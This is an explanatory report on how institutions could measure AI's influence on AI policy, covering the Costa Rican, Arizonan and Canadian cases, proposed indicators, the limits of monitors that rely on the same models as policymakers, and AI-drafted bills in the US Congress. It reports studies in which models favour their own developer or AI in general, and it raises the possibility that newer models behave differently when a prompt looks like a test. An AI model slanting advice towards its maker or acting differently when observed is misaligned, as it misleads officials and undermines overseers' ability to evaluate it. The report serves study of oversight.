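# Which institutions could track AI's influence on AI policy

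## What would be measured, and what a monitor needs

Legislators and government officials in several countries use large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to look things up, summarise documents and draft text. Some of the policy they work on concerns AI itself. In 2023 Costa Rican legislators introduced a bill, drafted by ChatGPT, to regulate AI. In 2024 Arizona enacted a law on deepfakes (digital impersonations of people), and its sponsor had used ChatGPT to write the definition of a deepfake. Canada's industry ministry used models from four companies to process the public's views on the country's next AI strategy, and published a summary in early 2026.

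AI's influence on AI policymaking is the difference that an AI system's output makes to a rule, law or official position about AI, compared with what people would have decided without it. Nobody can directly observe what they would have decided. Most of the records that would help to reconstruct it, such as what an official asked a chatbot and how it replied, are held by governments or the companies that supply the software. Lobbying by AI companies is a separate subject, which matters here mainly because the same companies may fund, staff or equip the monitor.

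### Where AI enters the work

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) treats policymaking as information processing and divides it into four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policy. A model can be used in any of the four, and its use leaves different traces in each.

An official who asks a chatbot for relevant laws or studies gets a selection, and whatever it leaves out may never come up. Fourie and colleagues point out that material missing from a model's training data will be largely missing from its output, and that the data behind many commercial models come mostly from a few languages and countries. Evidence that officials use chatbots this way tends to be small and accidental. For example, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties,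 a campaign group, had complained that at least one link in a European Commission reply to a document request came from ChatGPT.

Using AI for interpretation leaves even less of a trace. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, lists uses such as detecting ambiguities in a legal text, connecting it to earlier acts and flagging its obligations and penalties. He also cites a study that used a language model to write scenarios of how the European Union's AI Act would affect work, well-being and security. If an official read such scenarios before taking a position on the Act, nothing in the final document would need to show it.

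Synthesis is the function with the best public example. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the industry ministry's summary mentioned above, covers more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 respondents, plus 32 reports from an expert task force. Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the material into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. Fourie and colleagues think current models are perhaps most capable at drafting, and the Costa Rican and Arizonan texts are both examples of it.

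Persuasion is a fifth channel, and it can work through any of the other four. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, on an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions were biased towards one position. People who saw these suggestions shifted their views towards that position. According to Scientific American, they tended not to notice that their thinking had changed, and warnings before or after the task did not help. It is unclear whether an official who has worked on AI policy for years would shift as much.

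### Used, adopted, decisive

Evidence about any of these channels comes in three levels: that someone used an AI system, that the final text adopted the system's output, and that the outcome changed as a result. People often confuse these levels.

Suppose an AI bill contains the clause "A developer shall report a serious incident to the Authority within fifteen days of confirming its cause", where a ministry lawyer's earlier draft had "within seventy-two hours of becoming aware of it".

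To establish that AI was used, a monitor needs a trace, such as a disclosure statement, a record that a lawyer pasted a clause into a chatbot on a certain day, or a result from an AI-text detector (software that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote). None of these shows that the chatbot changed the substance of the clause, since the lawyer may have asked it only to fix the commas.

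To establish adoption, the monitor needs the chatbot's answer and the successive drafts, all dated. If the words "within fifteen days of confirming its cause" appear in the answer on Monday and first appear in the draft on Tuesday, that is good evidence of adoption. The evidence is weaker if an existing statute has the same fifteen-day period, because the lawyer could have copied it from there.

It is much harder to establish whether the chatbot changed the outcome. To judge what the ministry would have done without it, the monitor would need minutes, interviews and the other submissions on the file. If the responsible committee had settled on seventy-two hours before the lawyer opened the chatbot, and nobody else had asked for more time, the case for influence is fairly strong. If three companies had already asked for fifteen days, the change might well have happened anyway. An experiment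 could help a little. Several drafters would get the same instructions, only half of them would use the model, and the monitor would compare the deadlines they chose. This would show only how the model tends to affect deadlines, because an experiment cannot rerun the decision on this bill.

The levels also don't have to come in order. A minister might drop the whole clause after a long exchange with a chatbot, which would change the outcome without leaving any adopted wording to find.

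The real cases mostly stop at the second level. KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024) reported that Representative Alexander Kolodin, who sponsored the law, openly said that ChatGPT wrote the definition and several human lawyers reviewed it. The final House vote was 57 to 0, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394*, so the chatbot's wording probably did not decide whether the bill passed. It may have affected which impersonations the law covers, but checking that would require knowing what definition the lawyers would have written themselves. In Costa Rica, legislators submitted ChatGPT's text to the legislature verbatim, according to Context's *ChatGPT drafts law as Latin America seeks to regulate AI*, which is about as complete as adoption can be. But the OECD's *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica* (2026),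 a database entry last updated in May 2026, still describes it as a bill.

Canada is more interesting because the evidence gets partway to the third level. ISED states that its summary includes elements of the models' output "paraphrased or taken directly", so adoption is documented. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, ran the 32 expert reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity and found that the official summary had softened the experts' advice. Some experts blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for holding Canada back, and the experts disagreed about how quickly to regulate, but the summary kept little of this. Geist's comparison cannot show how much of the softening came from the models and how much from civil servants, and he himself blames "government-speak". The summary is also only an input to the strategy. To trace the models' influence that far, somebody would have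 to sort the same material by hand, see whether the themes came out differently, and then find out whether ministers relied on the themes that changed. ISED has published the task force reports and the public responses, so anyone could do at least the first step.

### Seven indicators

Proof of a changed outcome will be rare, so a monitor would mostly work with indicators. An indicator is a measurement, repeated the same way over time, that provides evidence about AI influence without proving it. Seven indicators seem worth having.

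| Indicator | What a monitor would record | Level it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text in AI-policy documents | Share of text that a detector flags, in a fixed set of document series | Use |
| Prompt logs | Stored questions and answers from work on AI policy | Use; adoption if the drafts are available too |
| Carried-over passages | Wording that model output and the final text have in common | Adoption |
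| Fabricated references | Citations of sources that do not exist | Use, and adoption of an error |
| AI-written or AI-summarised consultation responses | Share of responses that people wrote with a model; models that officials used to sort them | Use, sometimes adoption |
| Shifts in officials' views | Answers to the same questions before and after work with a model | Possible change in outcome |
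| Reliance on one supplier | Number of offices whose tools run on one developer's models | None alone; shows how widely one model's slant could spread |

Prompt logs are the most informative of these and the hardest to get. *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (Castro Mora, 2023) is an exception. The bill's introduction includes the prompt, which begins with an instruction to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser. But without the model's full answer, the prompt shows only that AI was used. Fabricated references can be found without inside access, since anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a source exists. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy is a notable example of a document with such references. However, a careful office will catch them before publication, so finding none is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

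In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions, then gave them an AI-generated version and told them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Legislative drafters have more at stake and colleagues who check their work, so they presumably edit more often. Still, it would be unwise to assume that human review removes most of a model's wording.

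In the same study, over 10,000 readers rated paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. They rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points). The AI-assisted paragraphs also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures. An official who read thousands of such responses to a consultation would think the public somewhat more certain, and more uniform, than it is.

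The official may then use a model to summarise the responses, which adds a separate source of error. ISED required its system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. At exactly that rate, about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers would have been miscategorised, and if the mistakes fell mostly on unusual opinions, the summary would underrepresent them. There is no evidence that this happened, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* found the method for extracting the main points unclear, and outsiders can't easily rule out such a distortion.

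Measuring officials' views would require a survey panel, preferably with a comparison group that works without the model, because opinions about AI change for many other reasons. Measuring reliance on suppliers is more a matter of keeping records. Fourie and colleagues note that providers often switch these tools on by default and can change the terms without notice, so an office may not know how dependent it has become.

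### The political metrics in "Gradual Disempowerment"

Some researchers want figures of this kind because of a broader concern about human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. In its account, states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and influence them in other ways, and partly because states cannot function without human labour and thought. If AI systems supply both, states need their citizens less and voting loses some of its leverage. This could happen while each AI system does exactly what its users ask, so there may be no visible failure to alert anyone.

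Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They would also track the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and security agencies, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. In addition, they want early warnings of feedback loops between different parts of society. AI policy seems a likely place for such a loop, since a rule that lets governments use AI more freely also increases AI's role in writing the next rule.

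Their forecast is speculative, and they give no formulas or thresholds for the metrics. But a legislature has ordinary reasons to know where its AI laws come from, so it could want the measurements without accepting the forecast. Measuring complexity seems the least useful proposal for this purpose, because laws can become complicated without AI, and a model can also make a text simpler. The seven indicators are mostly a more detailed version of the proposal to track AI's role in policy formation. Kulveit and colleagues don't resolve how to tell useful assistance from the displacement of human influence, and the indicators share this difficulty, since either could produce a long prompt log.

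### Four tests for a monitor

A monitor first needs access to data. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, observe that procurement records, supplier agreements and usage logs are often available only to insiders or through a government's own reports. US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI applications, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Atkinson and O'Bryan therefore favour running detectors on public documents, which outsiders can do without permission. The maker of the detector they used helped fund the work, which gives them some stake in that conclusion.

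A monitor is independent of developers if no AI company can use money, jobs or access to models to reward or punish it for its findings. Ties to developers can build up quickly. In the Canadian consultation, Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the expert task force, and a Cohere model was among those that analysed the task force's reports. Nothing suggests that these ties altered the summary, but a monitor with similar ties would have trouble convincing anyone that its findings were unaffected.

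Technical capacity means being able to match model output against drafts, run a detector and know its error rate, and design a survey that can pick up a real change of view. It also means testing the monitor's own tools. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) used language models to fill in survey answers from policy texts. Agreement was high, at 84–95%, for structured items such as the type of policy instrument, but differences remained in free-text answers. Judging whether a summary has changed the emphasis of its sources is much closer to free text, so a monitor could not leave it to a model without human checks.

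Shared model dependence occurs when a monitor uses the same AI models as the policymakers it observes, or models from the same developers. Geist's comparison has this weakness, because he used ChatGPT and one of the ministry's four models also came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models tend to omit a certain kind of objection, both summaries could lack it and the comparison would not reveal the omission. Experiments on model partiality are relevant to how likely that is.

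A monitor also needs independence from the officials it observes, because they hold the logs and write the disclosures. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received the complaint about the Commission's ChatGPT link and had earlier asked the Commission about its use of AI to analyse public feedback. Yet the Ombudsman's own AI pilot uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and the office lists the Commission as a data processor for it. The pilot therefore combines shared model dependence with reliance on the observed body, though this doesn't mean the office would be lenient with the Commission.

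Officials' own accounts are also unrepresentative, even when they are honest, because a monitor that depends on volunteers will mostly hear from people who are proud of what they did. The Costa Rican legislators used ChatGPT to draw attention to the need for regulation, and Kolodin was happy to talk to reporters about his definition. An official who quietly adopted a deadline that a chatbot suggested has no such reason to mention it.

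## The risk of relying on the same AI models as policymakers

A monitor with thousands of policy documents to read will probably want to use a language model, and the easiest one to get is often one that policymakers already use. For example, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, has its own AI tools. Shared dependence on a model is what weakened Geist's comparison, and it does harm if the model has a slant, meaning a consistent lean towards one position or interest.

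Suppose a ministry uses a model to summarise 5,000 responses to a consultation on AI audits, and the summary omits a complaint that small firms couldn't afford the audits. If the monitor uses the same model to check the summary against the responses for important omissions, the model may well miss the complaint again, because whatever in its training led to the first omission still affects it. The second check could still catch the complaint, because looking for omissions is a different task from summarising.

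In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions, then compared the grades with the correct answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. The overrating was worse for models from the grader's own company or family. The problem is smaller for a monitor that only counts AI-written text with a detector such as Pangram, since the detector doesn't have to judge whether the text is fair.

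### Slants towards the developer

For AI policy, an obvious worry is that a model will favour the company that made it, since the rules would bind that company. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for this by giving 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The 25 prompts asked for things like a summary, a view on whether the story's author was fair, or advice on whether to boycott the company.

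Another model then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, and the average of these ratings was the answer's favourability. Some models answer favourably about every company, and some stories are worse than others, so Finke and Casper fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the answering model, the story, the prompt and the rating model. Partiality is the extra favourability that remains when a company's models discuss bad news about that company, as a fraction of the rating scale's full range. A score of 1 would mean the most favourable possible answers about the company itself and the least favourable about all the others. A score of −1 would mean the reverse, and 0 means no difference.

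xAI's models had the highest partiality, at 0.148, which works out at about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, all clearly above zero. The scores for Alibaba (0.004), Meta (−0.003) and Google (−0.011) were statistically indistinguishable from zero. These numbers look small, but a model would have to be absurdly biased to come anywhere near 1. In all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. That may be real progress, or the newer models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that possibility in at least 23 answers.

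Two of the prompts come close to policy advice. One asks whether the story is a reason to regulate the company more, and the other asks how regulators should respond. Given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered that the allegation was not a valid reason to regulate DeepSeek more. But Finke and Casper chose that answer because it was unusually favourable, and the partiality scores combine these two prompts with 23 others. The study also had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it can't show whether any company intended the effect.

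Finke and Casper also checked whether the rating models gave kinder ratings when the story concerned their own developer, and found no sign of it. xAI's model scored only 0.003 in this role. This counts against the worry about monitors, because rating somebody else's text is close to what a monitor would do. However, each rater worked from a rubric that described a favourable answer to that prompt. A monitor searching for a missing objection often can't write such a rubric, because it doesn't know what is missing.

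A preference of this kind can depend on a single line of text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model writes one of two names beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names over a competitor's in 87–98% of the items. But GPT-4o showed almost no preference through the API, the interface that programmers use, where no standing instruction identifies it as ChatGPT. When the researchers added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, the preference returned. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, the preference switched almost entirely to Gemini, and its preference for OpenAI over Google fell from 98% to 10%.

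Lehr and colleagues also ran tests that were closer to policy advice than word lists are. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate, security software and a medical chatbot, each with some connection to one model or its rival. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity in their instructions. The gaps were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the models' ratings varied so little that the matching option was rated higher an estimated 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9%. These decision tests covered just two models, both now old, and none of the decisions concerned a law.

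Still, the experiments suggest that a monitor should test the same product that the official uses. Testing the same model through the API could miss a slant in the official's version. The monitor could also easily leave out the line that assigns the model an identity in its own copy. This is probably only a partial fix, because models with no assigned identity still preferred words like "me" to words like "them".

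### Slants towards AI in general

A slant in favour of AI itself would be harder to avoid by changing supplier. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) first appeared in January 2026 and has since been revised. The revised version tests 11 models for such a slant in three settings.

In the first, the models answered 100 questions asking for the top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, at an average position of 1.2 when it did. Nobody knows how often it should appear, so this shows only that it is prominent. The prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" current options, wording that seems to make the models mention AI more often.

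The other two settings have correct answers. The models estimated salaries for 2,004 US jobs held by workers on H-1B visas, half with AI-related titles and half in closely matched jobs without them. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. In a follow-up, changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by 10.2%, more than the actual difference in pay could explain. The models also estimated how many degrees US institutions had awarded in AI and in neighbouring computing subjects. The ratio of estimated to actual degrees was 28% higher for AI than for the other subjects (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). Every model's estimates were skewed towards AI for both salaries and degrees.

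None of this shows that a model would recommend lighter regulation, but a model could still affect policy indirectly. For instance, a ministry might ask a model what a licensing rule would cost, and the model might overestimate the value of the AI jobs at stake. A monitor that checked the estimate with another of the 11 models would probably find the estimate reasonable.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured slant in the advice that models give real officials about AI regulation. Finke and Casper's regulation prompts are probably the closest, but researchers posing as ordinary users sent them, and the study didn't follow anyone's decisions.

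Several recent papers study related questions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests six commercial models as advisers to legislators, using Romanian parliamentary data, but it isn't about AI regulation. *GPS-Bench* (2026) is about AI bills, but it asks models to forecast whether the bills will pass and whom they would affect. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), models from different developers score AI and technology laws. Their antitrust scores for the EU's Digital Markets Act ran from 79 for GPT-5.2 to 100 for Gemini 3 Pro. The developer evidently makes some difference to the scores, but the scores alone don't show which model, if any, is slanted.

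A suitable study would resemble the drafting experiment on incident-reporting deadlines, but with real officials, models from several developers, and judges who don't know which official used which model. To test the monitor as well, the researchers would give each draft to two reviewers, one using the same model as the official and one using a different model. The obstacle is probably recruiting the officials, since the rest is fairly routine.

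### How often two checks miss the same document

Even without that study, we can work out how much shared errors would matter. Suppose an office produces 100 slanted documents. Its own check misses 30 of them, and the monitor's check of the same 100 also misses 30. The important number is how many documents both checks miss.

Each check misses a slanted document with probability *p*, here 0.3, and the two checks' errors have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The first term is the chance if the checks were independent, and the second is the increase because they tend to miss the same documents.

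- If the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both checks miss 9 documents. The monitor catches 21 of the 30 that the office let through.
- If *ρ* is 0.5, both miss 19.5, and the monitor catches 10.5.
- If the errors are identical (*ρ* = 1), both miss all 30, and the monitor catches nothing that the office hadn't already caught.

In all three cases, the monitor misses 30% of slanted documents. If it tested only its own tool and reported that it catches 70% of them, the report would be accurate but could be useless.

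The evidence on whether different models make different errors is fairly discouraging. Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

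*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. By a standard formula, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

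Newer models don't seem to be better in this respect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of the most capable models and those of small open-weight models (models whose developers publish the parameters, so that anyone can run a copy).

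The table puts these correlations into the invented example, keeping the 30% miss rate.

| Office's model and monitor's model | Error correlation | Slanted documents that both miss | Office's misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One highly capable, one small open-weight (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Average pair among nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
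| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 20.8 | 9.2 |

These results are only a rough guide, because none of the tasks involved finding slant in a policy document. The correlation could be higher for that task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation could also be lower for some slants. If GPT-5.5 is lenient toward OpenAI, there is no particular reason to expect the same of a Google model.

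### Remedies

Using models from several developers therefore works well against slants towards one company, but does little about slants that most models share. A monitor should probably do it anyway, because it is cheap. The monitor should treat disagreement between the models as a reason to look closer, but give agreement much less weight, because even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

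Another advantage of open-weight models is that a monitor can keep a fixed copy, which no developer can change or withdraw. However, the small models in Hossain and colleagues' tests were right only about 66% of the time, which would offset some of the benefit of their low correlation. If the monitor's open-weight model missed 50 of the 100 slanted documents instead of 30, about 17 would get past both checks at a correlation of 0.07. That is still fewer than the 21 in the last row of the table, but more than half of the advantage is lost.

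Publishing a model's parameters doesn't remove slant either. In Finke and Casper's study, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had a partiality of 0.047, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.031. On AI in general, the January version of Trabelsi and colleagues' paper found that closed models inflated AI salaries more than twice as much as open-weight ones. That gap disappeared in the revised version, which tested newer models, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest salary effect (18.9 points).

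A monitor could use seeded test documents to measure what it misses. It would take summaries that people had written and checked by hand, remove an objection or soften a recommendation in some of them, and mix them in with the real documents. Since it would know which ones it had altered, it could count how many it failed to catch. If the office ran the same documents through its own check, the monitor would also learn how many both had missed, and wouldn't have to guess how correlated their errors were. For model graders in general, Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

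The set of seeded documents needs to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the miss rate. If a check missed 12 of 40, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and even with 200 documents missed at the same rate, the range would be about 24% to 37%. A clumsy alteration might also let the model detect the test. The main weakness is that people can only seed the slants they think of.

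Human samples don't have that weakness. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written comments on proposed US rules with comments that people had submitted. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of the human claims. The models' comments were also spread across 78–99% of a proposal's provisions, while the human comments concentrated on a few and covered only 46%. A monitor that relied on a model to predict objections in a consultation would therefore expect too little outright opposition, and might approve a summary that left most of it out.

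Telling the model to watch for bias may not be enough. The political scientist Justin Grimmer, whose study had people rate the political slant of chatbot answers, told Fox Business that models write more neutrally when instructed to, but can't assess bias as his respondents could (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

Having people read a sample of the answers needn't take very long. In the Canadian consultation, a monitor could draw 600 of the 64,600 answers at random and have people read them before they see the official summary. At two minutes per answer, one reading of the sample would take 20 hours. An opinion that appeared in 1% of the answers would turn up about six times in the sample, and the chance of missing it would be well under 1%. The sample could still miss rarer opinions, or a technical point that only one respondent made.

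If a monitor could afford only one of these remedies, the human sample looks like the best choice, because it can expose a slant that all the models share and nobody thought to test for. Human readers have slants of their own, so a monitor should use several and record where they disagree. Human readers' errors also overlap, but less than the models' do. On the task where Kohli's nine models were worth about two independent votes, the human annotators were worth nearly six.

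## Legislative drafting and research offices in the US Congress

The US Congress already employs people who read draft policy closely. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills, and the Senate has an equivalent office. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers policy questions for both chambers and summarises bills.

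As early as January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu introduced H. Res. 66, a ChatGPT-written resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI. Akin Gump's *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023) gives his prompt, which told the chatbot that it was Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution on the subject. Use and adoption are both clear, but the effect on policy was probably close to zero, because Lieu had decided what the resolution would support before he typed the prompt, and a House resolution of this kind doesn't make law.

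### AI-drafted bills at the Legislative Counsel

On 17 August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that AI-drafted bills were straining the House office that writes legislation. According to Stan's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026), Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting told him that AI use was becoming routine in the House. Outside groups were also using Claude and ChatGPT to write bill text.

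The same few mistakes kept coming up. Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI would miss whether funding should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* recounts that some drafts defined "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Drafts also cited existing law wrongly. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, thought this could put thousands of errors into the legal system, according to The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language summary of the Politico story.

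The most quoted claim is that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch. It comes from one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology. It is plausible, though, for reasons that aren't specific to AI. Warren Burke, the current Legislative Counsel, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that text from outside authors, human or computer, takes considerably longer to check and edit. A lawyer who receives a finished draft has to check every line and also work out what the client wanted. Politico's sources said that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply, so they may not be much help in explaining what they wanted.

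Congress's drafting lawyers were receiving polished bill text with unsettled policy behind it before chatbots made such text much easier to produce. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices before he wrote anything. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began to require actual bill text before it debated a proposal, and over time outside groups sent in more of their own drafts.

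Politico's sources described a burden, but nobody seems to have counted the AI-drafted bills or recorded the hours that lawyers spent on them. The Insider adds that nobody has identified a wholly AI-written bill that reached a vote in either chamber. The examples concern taxes and federal programmes, so they are weak evidence about AI policy.

The office's workload figures don't fill the gap. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke 2025) reports that requests for legislation rose 72%, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the 2023–24 Congress to 5,623 in the same period two years later. Gizmodo's story about AI, *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’*, cites this rise. But the number of bills introduced in the House had already grown from 6,536 in 2015–16 to 9,709 in 2021–22, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period, so something else was driving the growth and may still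 be contributing to it.

### What the lawyers could count

A bill usually starts with a member's or committee's staff, who bring the office an idea, some notes or a complete draft. A lawyer who specialises in that area of law discusses it with them and writes or revises the text, and they exchange drafts until the member is ready to introduce the bill. In 2023–24 the office prepared 30,494 bills but members introduced only 10,564, so about two-thirds of what the lawyers prepared never became public. The office recently brought its clients' emails and drafts together in one document system, so it should have much of the dated sequence of versions needed to show adoption.

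The simplest way for a drafting office to count the AI-written drafts it receives would be to ask on its request form, "Did an AI system write any of this text?" The answers would be incomplete because the subject is still taboo, according to one staffer who spoke to Politico. An AI-text detector could supplement them, but statutes are so formulaic that the office would first have to measure how often the detector labels human-written drafts as AI-written. It could test this on its own drafts from before late 2022, almost none of which could have involved a chatbot.

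False citations are easier to track, because the House already has software that catches some of them. The Comparative Print Suite shows staff how a bill would change current law, and it returns an error if it can't find where a change belongs, according to Engadget. The office could log those errors. People also get citations wrong, so the office would need to compare the error rate with that of older drafts. If the share of drafts that produced an error rose from 5% in 2021 to 12% this year, for example, the answers on the request form would help to show whether AI was responsible. The software wouldn't catch a citation to a real but irrelevant section, or a definition of "state" that is too narrow.

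To measure what survives, the office could compare the first draft it received with the bill the member introduced. Shared wording would be good evidence of adoption, but the comparison could badly understate a model's contribution. Suppose a chatbot drafts a bill requiring audits of AI developers with annual revenue above $100 million. The office's lawyers rewrite every sentence but keep the threshold, because their job is to express the member's policy faithfully and the member's staff asked for $100 million. Almost none of the wording would overlap, but the number that determines which companies the law covers would have come from the chatbot. The office would also need to track a few substantive choices, such as thresholds, deadlines and exemptions.

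Even then, the comparison would show only that the model's choice survived. A chatbot's draft may replace one written by a lobbyist or someone very junior. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. The office could at least check whether AI-written drafts tend to differ in substance from other outside drafts on the same subject.

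The office's lawyers would not review every bill. The office now has a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review, and AI-written drafts may well be more common there. The office could still run software on these drafts without anyone reading them. Members can also introduce bills that the office never handled, and The Insider reports that delays may lead more of them to do this. Since introduced bills are public, the office could count the ones that don't match anything in its files.

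In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee with a summary that included the phrase "Claude responded". According to Gizmodo, she then seemed to confirm in a post that her office had also used Claude to edit the legislation, but she deleted that post and wrote in a new one that her office had used the chatbot only for the summary. Outsiders can't tell which version is right. If the Legislative Counsel's lawyers prepared the amendment, their dated drafts could show whether Luna's staff sent in new wording, though not whether Claude wrote it.

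### Confidentiality and published totals

By law, the office maintains an attorney–client relationship with members and committees in all its communications with them. It couldn't publish a member's draft, or reveal that a chatbot had written it, unless the member agreed.

Burke already gives Congress the total number of requests, bills and amendments without naming any client, and could report the number of drafts containing AI-written text in the same way. If the office reported that 1,900 of the 15,000 drafts it handled in a year contained such text, nobody could work out whose drafts they were.

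Statistics on a small group of drafts can reveal which members submitted AI-written text, and the group of drafts on AI policy could easily be small. Suppose the office reported that all six drafts it received on AI chip exports in one quarter were AI-written. Anyone could look up which members had introduced bills on chip exports that quarter and infer that their drafts were AI-written. The office could avoid this by publishing a single yearly figure for all AI-policy drafts, and only if at least ten drafts contained AI-written text and at least ten did not. The minimum of ten drafts without AI-written text is needed because, if nearly every draft were AI-written, readers could make the same inference even from a large total.

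So confidentiality probably doesn't rule out the measurement. Members' reactions could be a bigger obstacle. Some members might choose the formatting track or skip the office altogether if they felt watched, and the lawyers would lose both the data and the chance to correct those bills. The office would be wise to get the House's approval before it starts counting.

### Approved tools and prompt logs

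The House and Senate rules on AI deal mainly with which products staff may use and what information they may enter. The Chief Administrative Officer approves products for the House, and the Sergeant at Arms approves them for the Senate. The first House rule on chatbots, from June 2023, allowed only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. The House barred Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 because of concerns about data leaks, then announced a trial of it for staff in 2025. By June 2026, staff in both chambers were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

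These rules don't stop anyone from drafting a bill with AI. McQue found no regulation that limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human drafter. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, point out that AI drafting requires no change in legislative procedure, since one legislator or assistant can start doing it.

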